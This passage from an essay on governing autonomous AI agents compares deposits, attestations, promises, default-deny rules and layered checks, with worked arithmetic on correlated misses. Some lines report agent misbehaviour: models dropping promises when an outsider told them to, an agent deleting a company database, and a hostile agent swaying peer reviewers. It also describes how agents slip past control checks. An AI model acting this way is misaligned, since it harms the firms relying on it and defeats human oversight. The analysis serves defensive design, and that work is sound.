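A deposit large enough to deter a breach may be far too small to compensate the victim, because the formula is based on the breaker's gain rather than the victim's loss. If the missing goods stop the buyer's factory for a week and cost it 500,000 euros, a deposit of 60,000 euros covers only 12% of the loss.

The difference is even larger for accidents. Nobody gained anything when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, so the formula would have required no deposit. Money also can't retrieve a leaked customer list or undo a dangerous prescription.

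An operator could deposit enough to cover the victim's loss, or buy insurance. This helps when money can compensate for the loss and somebody can estimate the amount in advance. When money can't repair the harm, it is better to make the agent unable to take the action, though somebody must first recognise that the action is dangerous.

### Delay and cost

Collecting attestations takes time, and each source needs a service that can provide signed answers. Salfeld-Nebgen considers this overhead proportionate for high-stakes actions but possibly excessive for routine ones.

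Suppose an attestation costs 5 euros in fees and staff time. Attestations for 48,000-euro payments are then worth buying if they prevent at least one total loss in every 9,600 payments. For 60-euro refunds, they would have to prevent at least one in every 12. A firm could therefore require attestations only for large payments and new accounts, but it would also need a running total to catch large payments split into smaller ones.

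Deposits tie up money. At an interest rate of 6% a year, locking up 60,000 euros for 30 days costs the supplier about 296 euros, a small part of its 8,000 euro profit. But a supplier with 50 such orders open would need 3 million euros in deposits, and a small supplier may not be able to raise even 60,000. Escrow lowers the deposit to 12,000 euros per order, but the supplier then has to buy materials before it can use the prepayment.

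## Whether promises replace the other mechanisms or depend on them

Deposits, hubs and signed mandates make promises more reliable by adding money, a rule or proof of identity. This suggests that promises are of little use without the other mechanisms. Promise theory suggests instead that the other mechanisms depend on promises, since it treats a rule or a contract as a set of promises that somebody has chosen to keep.

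### The case for replacement

The replacement thesis is that agents' declared promises, assessed by those who depend on them, should replace filters, rules and permissions. Burgess provides much of the argument for this thesis, but he also recommends imposed constraints, so he does not draw the same conclusion.

1. An outside rule controls only the actions that its author managed to describe.
2. Nobody can describe in advance everything an autonomous agent might do. Burgess warns that logic "only works in simple scenarios that can easily be enumerated".
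3. An order works only if the recipient notices it and is able and willing to follow it.
4. The agent has the most direct information about its own abilities and plans, so it is in the best position to declare what it will do.
5. Those who depend on the agent can compare its conduct with its declarations, then rely on it more or less.

Burgess adds that agents are more likely to keep a constraint they accept voluntarily than one that somebody manipulates them into accepting. He gives no measurements to support this. In tests, several language models dropped their promises when an uninvolved colleague told them to.

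The argument applies to a firm that tries to write a rule for every harmful act, but not to one that uses default deny. A gateway that can pay only three accounts blocks all other payments without anyone having to list them, and it works whether or not the agent is willing to comply. Oswal and Cadeddu favour default deny even though they say an agent's purpose is to attempt the unanticipated.

Promises also have a listing problem, because they may not cover actions that nobody thought to mention. Suppose the payments agent promises to pay only accounts in the supplier record. If the firm relies on promises alone, the agent could delete the record, email it to a stranger or accept offers without breaking its promise. Default deny would block these actions unless someone had allowed them. The agent could promise to do nothing except pay listed accounts, but that would be the same rule as default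 deny, with no gateway to enforce it.

The claim that promises replace the other mechanisms is more persuasive between firms. A supplier can't install a rule in its customer's payment system, so it has to rely on what the customer promises to do.

### What a promise needs

According to the dependence thesis, a promise is useful for governing an agent only if four other things are in place:

- a promiser that lasts, which requires identity
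- a way to tell whether the promise was kept, which requires observation
- a consequence for breach, which requires a rule or a loss
- a reason to believe the promise beforehand, which requires trust

Three cases test these premises. In the first, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent meet online as strangers, with no platform governing both. In the second, a contractor's agent promises to erase a firm's old server only after checking that the new copy works. The erasure will happen once and can't be undone. In the third, a firm's payments agent promises the same firm's cash-planning agent to send nothing before noon.

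| | Strangers | Erasing the server | Agents of one firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting promiser | Needed, unless a third party holds the money | Needed until the erasure, and afterwards for accountability | The firm lasts even if the agent doesn't |
| Observation | Needed from a source that both accept | Needed before the erasure | The firm has the logs |
| Consequence | Needed if breaking the promise pays | Comes after the damage | Correction or shutdown |
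| Reason to believe | No shared history | At most, a record of similar jobs | Tests and earlier logs |

A lasting identity matters most between strangers, because an agent without one can break its word and return under another name. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. Websites have Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that issues certificates of identity, but agents have no equally trusted issuer. However, if a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, the buyer can recover it even if the seller's agent disappears, so a promise does not always need a lasting promiser. Inside a firm, an agent may exist only for a single task, so the firm has to record the agent's promises and pass them to the next agent.

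The observation premise raises what Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, calls the oracle problem: evidence that depends on measured conditions is only as trustworthy as whoever measures them. His solution is to let anyone repeat the calculation from public data, which works for counting signed records but can't establish whether a lorry reached a warehouse. Having the logs isn't always enough either. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a verifier in their own system verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Its status was based on the absence of errors, so an idle verifier looked the same as a working one.

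Promises in general need no common observer, because each party may assess a promise for itself, but whoever holds a deposit has to decide whether to return it. In the server case, observation after the erasure establishes only who was at fault. The firm therefore needs evidence that the copy works before the agent can erase anything, as under Salfeld-Nebgen's attested preconditions.

The consequence premise is the weakest of the four. It holds only where an agent would otherwise gain by breaking its promise. If two agents promise to use a database at different hours, for example, neither needs a penalty to keep its word, because both lose if they collide. Burgess points out that an agent that can't punish a partner can still leave, which may be enough when the partner values future business. But leaving doesn't deter a stranger that never planned to return, or an agent that builds up trust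 and then breaks its word when the stakes are highest. A fine between agents in the same firm would only move the firm's own money around.

Strangers also have no shared record from which to estimate reliability. Burgess says that simple systems may have to start with a 50-50 guess. Reid and colleagues advise firms to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile, because a hostile agent can behave well while others are judging it. If a gateway prevents a breach, the parties don't have to believe the agent, but they do have to trust the gateway's operator. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite their signed log. Anyone with an earlier copy could detect the change but couldn't prevent it.

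### What a permission leaves open

The other mechanisms also depend on promises, because a permission only sets limits on what an agent may do. The firm's policy lets its agent pay a supplier up to 50,000 euros. A supplier that reads the policy still can't tell whether or when the agent will pay, or whether the firm owes anyone the money.

A payment credential from Kroehl's company combines rules, identity and reputation but does not close this gap, because a shopping agent could comply with it fully and never place an order. The credential lets the agent place orders at one shop, but not open the shop's administration pages. The agent may act only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time, at most 20 times an hour, and only with counterparties whose trust score is at least 60. The credential also names its issuer and holder and has an expiry date.

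Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) argue in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* that identity and delegated authorisation can't determine whether an authorised action should go ahead in the current circumstances, much as Fatmi argues about logins. Their system, AgentBound, adds behavioural policies that apply while the agent runs, and keeps refreshing them for long-running agents. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that most access controls don't factor in what the agent did before.

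Better rules can close both of these gaps, for instance by taking earlier actions into account, but not the gap that matters to the supplier, because a monitor that can only stop actions can't make the agent pay. The supplier has a claim only if the firm has promised to pay. The two kinds of dependence are therefore unequal. A firm can forbid its own agent to do something without any promise from the agent, but two firms can't plan a delivery and a payment unless each promises to do its part.

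### How two frameworks combine the mechanisms

Two frameworks published in August 2026 combine several of these mechanisms. Oswal and Cadeddu derive five "primitives", or basic functions, from the questions a firm must answer about an agent:

- Discovery: does the agent exist, and does the firm have it on record?
- Identity: what is the agent, provably?
- Governance: may it take this action? The decision has to come before the action.
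- Attestation: what happened, in a form that outsiders can check?
- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has that changed?

They argue that no primitive can replace another. Proof of identity, for example, is only "a label" until somebody attaches a policy to it. An agent that never contacts the control system escapes every check that begins with a request. And if an attacker has replaced one of an agent's components, the agent can still prove its identity, request only permitted actions and leave an accurate record of them.

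Reid and colleagues first divide agent systems into tiers by who governs the agents. In one tier, a single organisation governs them all. In the next, several organisations share a framework with two layers. The agreement layer sets out what participants owe one another, including how they will settle disputes and divide liability. The infrastructure layer contains shared technical systems, such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. In the last tier, agents meet in open environments with no central authority.

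| Mechanism | Oswal and Cadeddu | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Not a primitive | Each organisation filters what its agents read and send |
| Rules | Governance | Limits on permissions, approval points and automatic cut-offs |
| Identity | Identity | A shared system on which other controls depend |
| Reputation | Not a primitive | Part of the infrastructure layer, and dependent on lasting identities |
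| Promises and commitments | Not a primitive | Contract terms in the agreement layer, and commitment devices such as smart contracts in the infrastructure layer |

Oswal and Cadeddu are mainly concerned with a firm's control over its own agents, so they can leave out promises. Reid and colleagues need promises once agents deal with other organisations. They describe a buyer that authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware, then lowers the limit to 10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it commits the buyer to a sum above the new limit. The buyer can't undo this alone, because the seller may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors.

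The remedies combine several mechanisms. The agent confirms its authority again before closing the deal. Both agents state the terms in a fixed format so that their principals can compare them. A waiting period gives the principals time to intervene, and the marketplace handles any remaining dispute. The limit protects the buyer, while the agreed terms and the dispute process also protect the seller.

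Neither framework comes with evidence that the combination reduces harm. Oswal and Cadeddu's software is running, but only in a few private pilots, and their supply-chain checks are separate tools that don't yet affect any decision. They report from building the system that each governed agent needs a companion program to obtain and renew its credentials, which they call the largest obstacle to adoption. They also concede that checks inside an agent's own process are enough if the agent has a short, fixed list of actions, deals with no outsiders and will never have to prove to a third party what it did.

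Reid and colleagues draw on published research and consultations with people in industry. Many of the experiments they cite are simulations, and they found that firms rarely build systems in which agents deliberately coordinate. For open environments, they say that no reputation system in use both resists fake identities and encourages negative reports. Their framework therefore gives good reasons for combining the mechanisms, but doesn't show how much safety each one adds.

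### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose one check misses 5% of harmful payments and another misses 10%. If either can stop a payment, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it:

share that both miss = 0.05 × *c*,

where *c* is the share of the first check's misses that the second also misses. If their errors are independent, *c* is 10% and the checks jointly miss 0.5%. If both lack the same fact, *c* can be as high as 100%, and they jointly miss 5%. The second check then adds nothing.

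Most real pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that for a share *h* of harmful payments, both checks lack a fact they need and so miss every one. If their errors on the other payments are independent, and their overall miss rates are still 5% and 10%, then

share that both miss = *h* + (0.05 − *h*)(0.10 − *h*) / (1 − *h*).

| Harmful payments for which both lack the fact (*h*) | Share that both miss | Missed out of 10,000 harmful payments |
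|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 50 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 136 |
| 3% | 3.1% | 314 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 500 |

When *h* is 3%, at least 300 of the 10,000 harmful payments get through, no matter how many more checks the firm adds that lack the same fact.

Checks can share a weakness even when different teams run them. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model share its blind spots, so they may make the same mistakes when reviewing each other's work. Reviewers can also influence one another. In experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate between agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

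*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends prompts, access control, guardrails and content filters as layers of one defence. Prompts reduce how often an agent attempts something harmful, while access control removes whole categories of action. If better prompts halve the harmful attempts from 10,000 to 5,000, two independent checks miss 25 instead of 50. But the prompts may mainly prevent obvious attempts that the checks would have caught anyway, in which case the number missed falls by less.

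Layers also add false alarms. If one check wrongly blocks 1% of genuine payments and another 2%, together they block up to 3%.

In the altered-invoice fraud, all the checks can be missing the supplier's real account number. If the fraudster had the supplier record changed long enough ago to satisfy the waiting rule, then the filter, the rule, the agent's token and its promise to pay only listed accounts all depend on that altered record. The agent's good reputation doesn't show whether the account number is correct. Together, the five mechanisms miss nearly every fraud of this kind, however low their average miss rates are.

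A check that uses another source helps much more than another check against the record. Suppose *h* is 3% because of altered supplier records, so 314 of the 10,000 harmful payments get through, 300 of them because of those alterations. Another comparison with the record would still let at least those 300 through. If the firm instead phones suppliers on numbers it held before any change, and the calls catch 90% of the altered records, only 30 of the 300 get through. Even if the calls catch none of the other 14, the total falls to 44.

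An account number signed by the supplier would serve the same purpose as the call.
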